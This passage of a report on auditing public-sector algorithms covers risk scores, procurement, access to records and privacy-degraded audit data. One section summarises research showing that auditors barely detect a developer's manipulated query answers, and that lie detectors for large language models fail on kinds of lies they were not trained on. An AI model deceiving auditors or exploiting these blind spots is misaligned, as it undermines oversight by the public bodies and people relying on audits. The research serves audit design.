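However, the argument covers only mistakes in the record. A county can't do anything about a complaint that the formula gives too much weight to age, or that the program misread a correct rap sheet. The inventory lists no other way to appeal an automated score. It does list an appeal within the corrections department for manual scores, which trained staff sometimes calculate from the same Department of Justice information. Two people with the same record and score can therefore have different rights of appeal, depending on whether a computer or an employee calculated the score.

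The California Code of Regulations defines five values for the state's risk score in *California Static Risk Assessment* (2010): 1 is low risk, 2 is moderate risk, 3 is high risk of a drug offense, 4 is high risk of a property offense, and 5 is high risk of a violent offense. A separate section, *Determination of Highest Control or Risk Classification*, assigns a 5 to anyone who has no score at the time of release, so someone without a score can be treated the same as someone at high risk of a violent offense.

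Other software also uses the score. The department's parole violation system combines it with the seriousness of a violation to recommend a sanction, and uses it again to recommend whether to end someone's parole. Parole agents can override both recommendations if they give reasons, but this doesn't change the score. A higher score can also help a person, since people with moderate or high scores often get priority for education and job training in prison.

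The department has more control than its statement about appeals suggests. The regulation on the CSRA cites section 5058 of the Penal Code, which lets the head of the department make rules for prisons and parole. The department may be unable to change one person's 5, but it could start a rule-making process to change what a 5 means for everyone, or to stop treating a missing score as a 5. It would probably also need a new rule to revise the tool, because the regulation incorporates the December 2009 version. An auditor would therefore have to report a false conviction to the county, which alone can correct it, and a badly chosen weight to the department and its researchers.

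The rap sheets are incomplete. In *Los Angeles County Superior Court (LASC)*, the California Department of Justice disclosed that the court had found about 464,000 case outcomes from the past 60 years that it had never reported to the state. Because the CSRA counts convictions, a missing conviction would tend to make a score too low, while a missing order that set one aside could make it too high. Running the algorithm twice, as the department and the university do, would not reveal either problem if both runs used the same incomplete sheets.

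### Faults that no single institution owns

A court, a records office and a prison system can each follow their own procedures and still produce a wrong result together. In *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied such failures in Bangladesh by interviewing 41 people who had run into trouble using one institution's documents at another. The cases concern certificates, databases and online forms rather than AI models, but automated decision systems depend on the same kinds of records.

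One participant's family had paid a local property tax to a rural council for many years before their area became part of a municipality. The municipality accepted that the old receipts were genuine but had never received the records behind them. The council said it no longer had the authority to update those records. The family went back and forth between the two offices, and neither solved the problem.

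In another case, a woman's old-age allowance stopped when the government moved payments to mobile banking. Her record was missing from the new online system, and the details on her national ID did not match those for her SIM card. For months, officials told the family that a correction was on its way. A third participant had trouble with a job application because his ID gave his name as "Mohammad" and his university certificate used the common abbreviation "Md." Both documents were correct, but the recruitment board could not match them until the university confirmed in a letter that they belonged to the same person.

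Rahman and colleagues argue that separate audits would miss such faults. An auditor of the rural council and an auditor of the municipality could each find that the institution kept its records properly, because no official in either place was responsible for the transfer. The researchers propose that auditors examine the connection between the two institutions and compare both sets of records with what the person experienced.

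The researchers based this argument on interviews and ran no audits. They did not interview the officials involved, and they recruited people who had experienced problems, so the study can't show how common these failures are. A good auditor of a single institution might find more than the researchers suggest. Anyone who checked a sample of stopped allowances would probably have found the woman whose record was missing. But an auditor with power over only the allowance office could not have made another body correct the ID or SIM data.

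California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, began a project on missing case outcomes in January 2026 with courts in nine counties, including Los Angeles. Its main task is to identify what prevents the courts from reporting outcomes, according to minutes from the California Department of Justice (2026). The project is about court records, not algorithms, but it may improve the data that the CSRA uses.

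### How seven US cities buy AI

Agencies also share control with vendors and depend on them heavily. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from information technology or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. The researchers found participants through personal contacts. The sample leans toward large cities, so small towns may well be in a weaker position than the interviews suggest.

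In a formal procurement, a city publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract. This gives staff an opportunity to ask how a system works and to set conditions. But AI often arrives by other routes:

- Employees sign up for free services, such as ChatGPT, and accept the vendor's terms.
- Employees pay for a cheap tool with a city purchasing card. Below a certain price, which varies by city, they may not have to tell anyone.
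- A company, foundation or university donates a system. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software free of charge.
- The city "piggybacks" on a contract that another government has already signed, often without negotiating new terms.
- A vendor adds AI features to software that the city already uses, so there is no new purchase to review.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through routes like these, based on what staff in seven cities described rather than a count of purchases. In one city, the IT department often learned about small purchases only after another department had made them, while another city centrally reviewed everything involving an outside company, including donations.

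Price thresholds made sense when cheap purchases were usually low-risk. A procurement director described them as a way to "triage risk" by dollar value. With AI, price is a poor guide to risk. For example, one city employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

Even when a city had a contract, staff could not always get what they asked for. Vendors often cited intellectual property when refusing to provide information. They withheld model weights and training data, and some also would not disclose how accurate a system was for different demographic groups or whether they would train their models on the city's data. Some refused to give cities the data they had collected on residents or city employees. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract allowed only five support calls.

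Other vendors were more helpful. A drone company, for example, was open about the limits of its technology, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate. In another city, a gunshot detection vendor supplied no evaluations, so staff devised their own measures of whether the system worked. An agency can do this without seeing the code if it has its own records of what happened after each alert.

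What staff could demand from vendors also depended on their authority inside the city. In one city where a reviewer had to approve every AI purchase, an IT director refused to buy a product after the vendor said that basic information about the model's performance was proprietary. In cities where reviewers could only advise, purchases often went ahead after similar answers.

Cities also differed in their power to switch AI systems off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. But six of the 19 employees described difficulty disabling AI features in software that their city needed for everyday work, and a city has little chance of rejecting one part of a product it can't do without.

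At least seven of the employees thought vendors should be responsible for monitoring and auditing performance, partly because their agencies lacked staff and expertise. But an agency with a legal duty to audit would then be handing that work to the company whose product was being audited.

### What vendors disclose about their own systems

In 2023 a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition and wrote a standard questionnaire for vendors, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public organizations have used it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) analyzes 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine vendor representatives and ten public employees. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a rubric from the Center for Democracy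 & Technology, a nonprofit.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten others named a type of data, such as public government web pages, but rarely said where it came from or whom it represented.

Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results. Most of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. Some of the other 18 gave a number without enough information to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset. An official choosing between two products would have no common basis for comparing their accuracy.

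Some officials hoped to use the FactSheets to judge whether a system was good enough to buy, but the answers seldom allowed this. Agencies often relied instead on certifications under security and management standards, which provide little information about whether a model is accurate or biased. The coalition's review mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete, not that it is correct.

The FactSheets were more useful for starting conversations with vendors. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use it against them. Vague answers can also show officials what to ask next. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who reviews the output and how often the reviewers change it.

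Vendors had reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so companies treat them as advertising. They also worry that competitors will use public records requests to obtain anything they write to a government. These 39 vendors may be more forthcoming than vendors in general, because they had agreed to answer and the researchers worked closely with the coalition.

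The coalition has also drafted contract terms that would let cities audit a system's performance. But the terms apply only where a city can negotiate a contract, which leaves out free tools and many small purchases.

### When the vendor doesn't control the model

Some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer the questions because they had built their products on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for particular uses. A vendor that uses GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface does not know exactly what data OpenAI used to train the model. The agency can question its vendor, but it may have no contract with the company that made the model.

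Governments that write their own software can have the same problem. The UK government built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, in-house. But the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an article by Privacy International, a campaign group critical of such arrangements. The government can change the code around the model but not the model itself. Privacy International also reports that officials call their work with AI companies "collaborations" rather than procurement. If that description also determines which rules apply, the usual purchasing checks might not take place.

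California's cannabis regulator is building its packaging checker on an OpenAI model. The regulator wrote the prompt, which refers directly to its regulations. It then tested the tool on hundreds of images and found the answers "very comparable" to those of staff inspectors.

That result applies to the model the regulator tested. If OpenAI changed the model, the same prompt and picture could produce a different answer, even with no change to the regulator's own software. AI companies commonly let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the latest one. Choosing a fixed version delays the problem until the company retires that version. The California inventory does not specify which option the regulator uses.

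The regulator plans quarterly reviews for model drift, meaning changes in how the model behaves. It could rerun its original test images without access to OpenAI's code. But a changed model could be in use for up to three months before anyone noticed, because a change to an underlying model may not alter anything on the screen. By contrast, the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed knew about the new AI features that vendors would not let them refuse, because the features appeared in their software.

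### Is legal responsibility enough?

A lawyer might object that it doesn't matter who controls each part of the system, because an agency has to answer for its decisions whether it used its own software, a vendor's or none. Kuehnert and colleagues accept this premise, noting that public servants remain legally accountable for decisions shaped by opaque systems.

An agency's legal responsibility for its decisions helps the people affected by them. A claimant whom California finds ineligible for unemployment benefits does not have to sue Thomson Reuters or work out how the fraud score was involved. An administrative law judge can overturn the decision, and the Employment Development Department can pay the claim without changing the model. Legal responsibility also gives agencies a reason to bargain with vendors. One city procurement specialist described negotiating over whether a vendor would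 cover the city's costs if someone sued the city for bias.

But an agency can be responsible for a decision without being able to repair the tool behind it. If a judge overturns one refusal, the tool still scores the next claimant the same way. A vendor's promise to cover legal costs protects the city's budget but does not give anyone access to the code. US federal purchasing rules can also leave an agency without the code. *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (Hickok, 2022) points out that one category of information the rules cover, data on a product's "form, fit, and function", specifically excludes source code and algorithms. An agency that receives only this information is just as responsible for its decisions as one that has the code.

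Hickok draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work on "many hands" as a barrier to accountability. When many people contribute to a system, it is difficult to trace a harm to any one of them. Public law partly addresses this by giving the affected person a single body to hold responsible, but that body still has to find out whether the fault came from the data, the model, the threshold or the way staff used the result. Even when a court orders an agency to explain a decision, the agency can't provide information that its vendor never disclosed.

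An agency in this position can stop using the tool, which is the strongest practical power that responsibility gives it. The Employment Development Department could go back to checking claims by hand, though slowly. The corrections department would find it harder to abandon the CSRA, because state regulations require the score. If a court ordered the department to reconsider one parolee's score of 5, its staff could perhaps calculate the score by hand and correct that person's supervision level, but the false conviction would stay on the rap sheet until the county removed it.

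## Can auditors get the records and access they need?

An auditor needs evidence about the data, the model, the threshold and the staff to work out which of them caused a wrong score. The agency may never have recorded that evidence, may refuse to hand it over, or may hand over a version that hides the fault, such as a sample too small to show a difference between two groups. Better record-keeping would prevent gaps in the files, but auditors need legal power to overcome a refusal. Misleading data may do the most damage, because an auditor who doesn't notice the problem may report that a biased system is fair.

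### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag claims that may be fraudulent. An auditor could ask for the model's results, its code, the claims it processed or a meeting with the people who use it.

| What the auditor can see | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Totals for each group | Does the model flag one group more often, or make more mistakes about it? | Why the gap exists, and whether other groups face one too |
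| Black-box access | Does the result change when one detail of a claim changes? | Which rule or weight caused the change |
| Code and weights | How does the model combine the details of a claim? | Whom it flags in practice |
| Individual claims and their outcomes | Are the records accurate, and how often was the model right? | What caseworkers did with the flags |
| Documents and staff | Why did the office choose this model and threshold, and how do caseworkers use the flags? | Whether the staff's account matches what the model does |

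An auditor with the code but no claim records could describe the formula exactly without learning how many people it had wrongly flagged. Sometimes the crucial record is a non-technical one, such as the legal advice that officials withheld in the case of Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for collecting welfare debts.

Auditors have found faults in government software even when they had very limited access. In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher describe a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into software the Dutch tax administration used to detect childcare benefit fraud. The institute had only confusion matrices, tables that count a model's correct and incorrect predictions. It could not query the model or see the information behind each prediction. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against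 the government.

In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net had no real cases to examine, so in 2023 it rebuilt the family allowance fund's fraud detection model from what it knew of the formula and ran the copy on invented claimants. This method can show how the formula would score a single parent on a low income, for example, but not how many such parents the fund investigated.

Auditors rarely get access to the internals of a public-sector model. In one of the few exceptions that Zaccour and colleagues found, researchers worked with the Danish government to audit a model that predicts long-term unemployment. This cooperation allowed them to correct the system's problems as well as diagnose them.

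In 2021 Koulish and Evans audited one of ICE's risk assessment tools with individual records that they obtained through court orders. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) therefore went too far in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* when they argued that audits of government algorithms did not exist because nobody could conduct one without the agency's data, since immigration was one of their main examples. But they were right that outsiders have fewer options with governments than with websites. A researcher can test a job site with fictitious accounts, which a US court ruled in 2020 was not a crime, but can't safely test a visa system by filing invented applications.

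### Records that the agency never made

A record can be missing even when the agency did the work. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported on how the IRS manages AI risks. According to Targeted News Service, it did the audit because the federal AI memorandum M-25-21 had introduced new requirements in phases.

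Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that one of five IRS AI use cases had documents describing the testing procedures in detail, while the other four had no testing documentation. IRS managers and data scientists said in interviews that they had checked the quality of their data and whether it suited the purpose. The unit in charge acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made it a priority.

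Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is across the IRS, and missing paperwork doesn't prove the data was bad. The inspector general credited the IRS with carrying out the checks. But an auditor cannot repeat a check that nobody wrote down, or find out whether it covered the right groups of taxpayers. If the data later changes, staff have nothing to compare it with. The interviews worked only because the people who had done the checks were still there. Staff turnover was one reason the SBA could not explain its missing AI inventories.

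The inspector general also found that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of uses for AI (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it had already deployed "as of November 2026", seven months after the federal deadline. At least some of these systems were evidently in use before anyone had finished assessing them. IRS managers agreed with the findings and said they had already adopted standard procedures for checking data and recording the results.

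Even when an agency keeps records, they may be too poor to use. In July, Bramwell (2026) reported in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the same inspector general had found the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable. This limited the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots were working, and an outside auditor with full access to the same data would have had the same problem.

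### Records that agencies withhold

Outsiders can learn much less about the IRS's use of AI than the agency's inspector general can. GAO found that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, and that 65 of them were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt from public reporting as research and development.

Journalists and researchers usually have to rely on freedom-of-information laws. These generally cover only documents that an agency already holds, so a request can't produce test results if no one ran the test. Agencies can also refuse requests on grounds such as privacy. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited a welfare fraud model but could not get data on actual outcomes because of privacy objections. It could compare how often the model flagged different groups, but could not check how often the flags were right.

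Zaccour and colleagues conclude that public bodies rarely share information about their algorithms, despite freedom-of-information laws. Some requests do succeed. The news organization ProPublica used one to get individual records for its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, and compared the tool's errors for Black and white defendants. Other researchers have suggested that the dataset lacked some of the information COMPAS used, which may have affected the differences ProPublica measured between the two groups.

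The Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. Campaigners took the government to court, and SyRI ended in 2020. A legal challenge can therefore succeed where a request for an audit has failed. But stopping a system doesn't reveal how often it was wrong, and anyone SyRI had already flagged would still have needed that information to contest the result. The United Kingdom dropped a visa algorithm the same year after a legal challenge, and Zaccour and colleagues report that the government never released further information about it.

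Official auditors should have an easier time because they have a legal right to agency records. GAO tested that right in its review of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to modernize federal technology and increase efficiency. The executive order required agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examined whether six agencies had protected their systems and data when DOGE staff came in. The review covered data security and did not test any model or automated decision, but an algorithm auditor at GAO would depend on the same legal right and the same agencies' cooperation.

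The review took 18 months. DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but GAO could not determine how much access they had. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, describes how each agency responded:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that DOGE staff had various levels of access to eight systems. It provided limited training records and complained that GAO was placing "an undue burden" on its work.
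- The Department of Education confirmed that two of its six DOGE team members had access to its systems, but not what level of access they had.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that two DOGE representatives had taken its privacy and security training. It did not answer when GAO asked whether they needed further training to use a contract management system.
- The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) gave incomplete information and did not engage with questions about whether DOGE had followed its security rules.
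- The SBA and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information.

*Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO lacked statutory authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority" to do the work and obtain the information.

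The consumer bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. An agency facing a lawsuit has some reason to worry that anything it gives GAO will reach the plaintiffs. But GAO pointed out that it had routinely obtained this kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits, and that it must keep such records as confidential as the agency's head does.

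When agencies supplied records, GAO could reach conclusions, favorable or not. The National Labor Relations Board provided its sign-in logs, and GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had accessed the systems in question between April and July 2025. The Treasury bureau that handles federal payments supplied enough documents for GAO to rate 14 security controls, and GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only five.

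In a separate August 2026 report on DOGE personnel, GAO noted that ten agencies had also provided information late or not at all. A Washington Post investigation quoted a health department lawyer telling GAO that the department's "position has not changed" and that it wanted to close the matter.

DOGE was unusually contentious, though, so agencies might treat a request about an ordinary benefits algorithm differently. The SBA did not respond to GAO about DOGE, but its officials answered GAO's questions about the agency's AI inventories. The IRS let its inspector general interview staff about AI and accepted the findings. The DOGE review is evidence that an agency can obstruct an official auditor for 18 months, but it is weaker evidence that agencies usually do.

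### Data that hides the fault

An agency that wants to cooperate may still have to protect the privacy of the people in its records. It might release only totals, remove some of the data or create artificial records that resemble the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues tested how these practices affect audits by simulating audits whose correct results they already knew.

The researchers used two public datasets. The first covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. They trained a model on it to predict who would reoffend within three years. The second contains census survey answers from 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They used it to predict who had public health insurance, as an agency might do to direct help to people without it.

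The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and kept 30% for the audit. They measured the racial gap using the complete audit data, then degraded the data and measured the gap again. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the records. For the parole model, the gap was the difference between the shares of Black and white people predicted to reoffend. For the insurance model, it was the average of the differences between racial groups in how often the model correctly predicted that people had insurance and how often it wrongly predicted that they did.

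Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also created versions with large ones. They changed the race labels so that 95% of the people with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group.

The researchers added random noise to the totals in the confusion matrices using differential privacy, a method that makes it hard to tell whether any one person's record contributed to a total. With the full audit sample and a moderate amount of noise, every estimate of the gap fell within the range that the complete data gave. With the same amount of noise but only 1,000 records, between 20% and 65% of estimates fell within that range, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. The researchers still considered these estimates very unlikely to lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. An auditor could therefore trust the direction of the gap more than its exact size.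 But totals do not explain what causes a gap, and an auditor can compare only the groups that the agency chose to count.

Data minimization means sharing no more personal data than a task requires, and one way to do it is to give the auditor a smaller sample. This made the results unstable, though it did not bias them in either direction. When the model actually disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, it appeared to disadvantage white people instead in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500. A large gap was much less likely to appear reversed, but a small sample could still make it look considerably larger or smaller than it was.

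An agency can also minimize data by removing columns, such as a person's age or employment history. If the file already contains the model's predictions, this doesn't affect the measured gap. But if the auditor has to run the model on the reduced file, the predictions can change. The insurance model's results became unreliable after the researchers removed two or three of the least important columns. The parole model relied on a few strong predictors, so its results became unreliable only after they removed five to seven. Where the true gap was large, missing columns made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which columns the model uses can't tell that some are missing.

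Disadvantaged groups often have less complete records. To imitate this, the researchers deleted values from the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group. Large disparities between groups then looked somewhat smaller, and a fair model could appear biased. With 1% of the values missing, an average of 72% of estimates stayed within the correct range when the auditor could get the model's predictions, compared with 25% when the auditor had to rebuild the model from the data. These errors did not always change the overall conclusion.

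Synthetic data gave the worst results. The researchers used four programs that learn the statistical patterns in real data and generate artificial records from them. With data from one program, PrivBayes, the model appeared to treat both groups equally whether the true gap was small or large. Data from the other three showed a gap but understated it. Where the true gap was large, fewer than 1% of estimates for each program fell within the correct range. One possible reason is that such programs can remove or alter unusual records, which are more likely to belong to minorities.

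An agency could release synthetic data in good faith and still lead an auditor to clear a discriminatory model. Some audit frameworks, including those of the consulting firm Deloitte and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, already recommend synthetic data. A newer program might preserve group differences better than the four in the study, but the agency would need to show that the artificial records showed the same gap between groups as the real ones before an auditor relied on them.

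The simulations were easier than many real audits in some respects. The auditor always knew each person's race and actual outcome, and the researchers tested one problem at a time, while a real file may have several. But the versions with large gaps were extreme, and two datasets can't show how much error to expect elsewhere. The study supports a warning about particular methods more strongly than it supports any fixed minimum, such as 1,000 records.

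### Would the model's code help more than better data?

Auditors often ask to see inside a model, and vendors often refuse, as they did with many cities that tried to buy AI. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much difference this access makes. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, each for one audit task. They then varied the networks' access to the model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their size, which was used as a measure of computing power.

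The main result was that the most useful resource depended on the task. For measuring the gap between two groups, data and computing power helped the automated auditor more than access did. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 typically reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditor was large enough to use them. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without internal access.

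Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. In this test, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at spotting these false answers, however much data or computing power they had. Auditors who could also see the model's raw scores and internal layers did better, but still averaged only about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

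This is a problem for any agency that uses the federal memorandum's fallback and lets the vendor run the test. With an honest vendor and enough good test cases, the agency can measure group differences well this way. But it may be unable to tell from the predictions alone if the vendor has altered some of the answers.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell when a large language model was lying. With access to one of the model's internal layers and 100 conversations, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. But an auditor with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. Access to a model's internals can therefore make an auditor look more capable than it will be in new situations.

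The tests of group gaps and manipulation used small artificial models with five inputs, so their numbers won't carry over directly to a welfare system. Still, an agency that cannot get a vendor's code can run a useful test for discrimination if it can query the model freely and has good records of its own. It would need deeper access mainly if it suspected the vendor's answers were false or wanted to know why the model behaved as it did.

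### The case for limits, and for controlled access

Governments have good reasons not to give auditors everything they ask for. Benefit and prison records contain some of the most sensitive information governments hold, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft. GAO began its review of DOGE partly because of concern in Congress that broad access had left sensitive data vulnerable, and outside auditors could create the same risk.

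Agencies also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. If a welfare office revealed that it flags anyone who has changed bank accounts in the past month, a fraudster could wait until the month had passed. That risk justifies keeping the rule from claimants, but not from an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality. The risk is also smaller when a score depends on things people cannot change. The items in California's risk score for parolees are public, for example, but parolees who know them still can't change their past convictions.

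Vendors also have a real interest in protecting trade secrets. According to Goyal and colleagues, even black-box access can let people infer some of a model's characteristics or extract parts of its training data. A vendor could reasonably ask an auditor to accept limits on queries and agree not to work for a competitor.

Controlled access can meet many of these concerns. An auditor works with the real records in a secure facility, under supervision, and takes away only results that have been checked for personal information. The agency can log what the auditor opens, much as GAO used the labor board's sign-in logs to check on DOGE staff. Zaccour and colleagues note that the financial industry already has standardized audits despite similar risks. A group of UK regulators has suggested a "third-party sandbox" where outside experts could analyze algorithms without exposing private data. Auditors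 could also query a secure system that returns only totals with random noise added, which researchers have tried with the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a legal model for this access, although it covers large online platforms rather than public agencies. It gives approved researchers access to data and requires platforms to have independent audits at least once a year. The law protects privacy mainly when results become public, and a platform that wants to restrict access must justify it. European data protection law need not prevent auditors from getting personal data. It requires organizations to limit the data to what is necessary, but it also requires the data to be adequate for its purpose, and a file that doesn't show a racial gap is not adequate for an audit of discrimination when that gap exists.

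Controlled access also has drawbacks. An auditor working in the agency's facility depends on the agency for working hours, software and permission to remove results. Other researchers may be unable to check the findings because they can't see the same records. An agency could also use a slow approval process to delay an embarrassing result, so the rules would need deadlines and someone outside the agency to settle disputes.

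A secure facility also helps only if the agency accepts that the auditor has a right to the records. GAO already had to keep any records it received as confidential as the agencies did, but the SBA and the Department of Veterans Affairs still did not respond to its requests.

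## Is the model the right thing to audit?

Many audit rules focus on the software. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, covers hiring software but not the rest of the hiring process. The software is only one step in how an agency handles a person's case. An employee enters the person's details, a policy determines who comes first, the software produces a score, and another employee acts on the score or ignores it. Testing the software alone is enough only if the other steps make little difference to the result.

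### How an equal total can hide unequal parts

A common test for discrimination compares how often a process selects people from different groups:

Disparate impact ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ the reference group's selection rate

The reference group is usually the one with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign, but it doesn't prove discrimination. The threshold comes from US guidelines on employee selection issued in 1978.

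Suppose a public job service shortlists 260 of 1,000 male candidates and 260 of 1,000 female candidates. The overall ratio of their selection rates is 1.00, but an auditor who separates the jobs by pay gets different results.

| Jobs | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-paid | 180 of 600 (30%) | 138 of 600 (23%) | 0.77 |
| Lower-paid | 80 of 400 (20%) | 122 of 400 (30.5%) | 1.53 |
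| All | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 1.00 |

The service shortlists 42 fewer women than men for higher-paid jobs and 42 more for lower-paid ones, so the gaps cancel out and an audit of the total would miss both. But a woman who misses out on a well-paid job gains nothing when the service shortlists a different woman for a badly paid one. The gap in lower-paid jobs is also a warning sign, this time for men, whose shortlisting rate is only 0.66 of the women's.

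Testing each step only on its own can be just as misleading. Suppose a search tool returns the profiles of 600 out of 1,000 men and 510 out of 1,000 women, so the rate for women is 0.85 of the rate for men. Staff then shortlist 120 of those men and 90 of those women, and the rate for women at this step is 0.88 of the rate for men. Each step passes the 0.80 test, but women's overall chance of reaching the shortlist is 0.75 of men's, which fails.

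### Seven stages at Barcelona's employment service

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the whole process using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

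| Stage | Who acts | What the agency can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Submit the vacancy | Employer | Whether the requirements are discriminatory, because it has no review procedure |
| 2. Assign an analyst | Barcelona Activa | Whether different analysts make similar decisions |
| 3. Choose search terms | Analyst | Which terms the analyst chose |
| 4. Search the database | Analyst and TalentClue | How the platform matches and ranks people, and which filters the analyst used |
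| 5. Return profiles | TalentClue | Whom the search left out |
| 6. Draw up the shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst included or rejected someone |
| 7. Interview and hire | Employer | What happened to most candidates after the shortlist |

The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded how often they did.

Men and women seemed to do equally well overall, although the shortlists were less even. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

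| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women aged 46 to 55 also fell below the benchmark, with a ratio of 0.77. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlist.

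Some of the inequality appeared before anyone drew up a shortlist. The service matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary averaged €1,147 less than that of the vacancies it matched with men. Women tended to work in different sectors, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, which also existed within 15 of the 20 sectors. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

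The results also changed over time. In 2017 the shortlisting rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women, and by 2022 the gap was less than 1.3 points. The overall rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would still have been a little over 3 points, so something else probably changed too. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the service had become fairer or was dealing with different candidates. The records contain no mention of a deliberate attempt to fix the problem. An auditor who looked at only one year would have reported a much larger gap in 2017 than in 2022.

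TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor how it matches and ranks candidates, what weight it gives each factor, or whether it had tested for bias. Without this information or a record of the analysts' searches, Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates.

The study has other limits:

- **Missing data.** Gender was missing from 24% of entries. The ratio of 0.786 is so close to 0.80 that the missing entries could have moved it above the benchmark. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% was also higher than their rate in any salary band, so the salary comparison must leave out many entries.
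- **No qualifications.** The records did not include skills or experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women.
- **Weak hiring data.** The agency did not systematically collect results from employers, which makes the finding of equal hiring one of the least certain.
- **Small groups.** Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting ratio of 0.295 compared with men, but this came from only 285 entries. Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative. The figures for candidates from outside the EU look wrong. The paper gives the group's size as 242 and says that 0.077% of them reached employers, which would be less than one person.
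- **Repeated candidates.** The statistical tests treat every entry as separate evidence. Because one person can have many entries, the results are less certain than the tests suggest.
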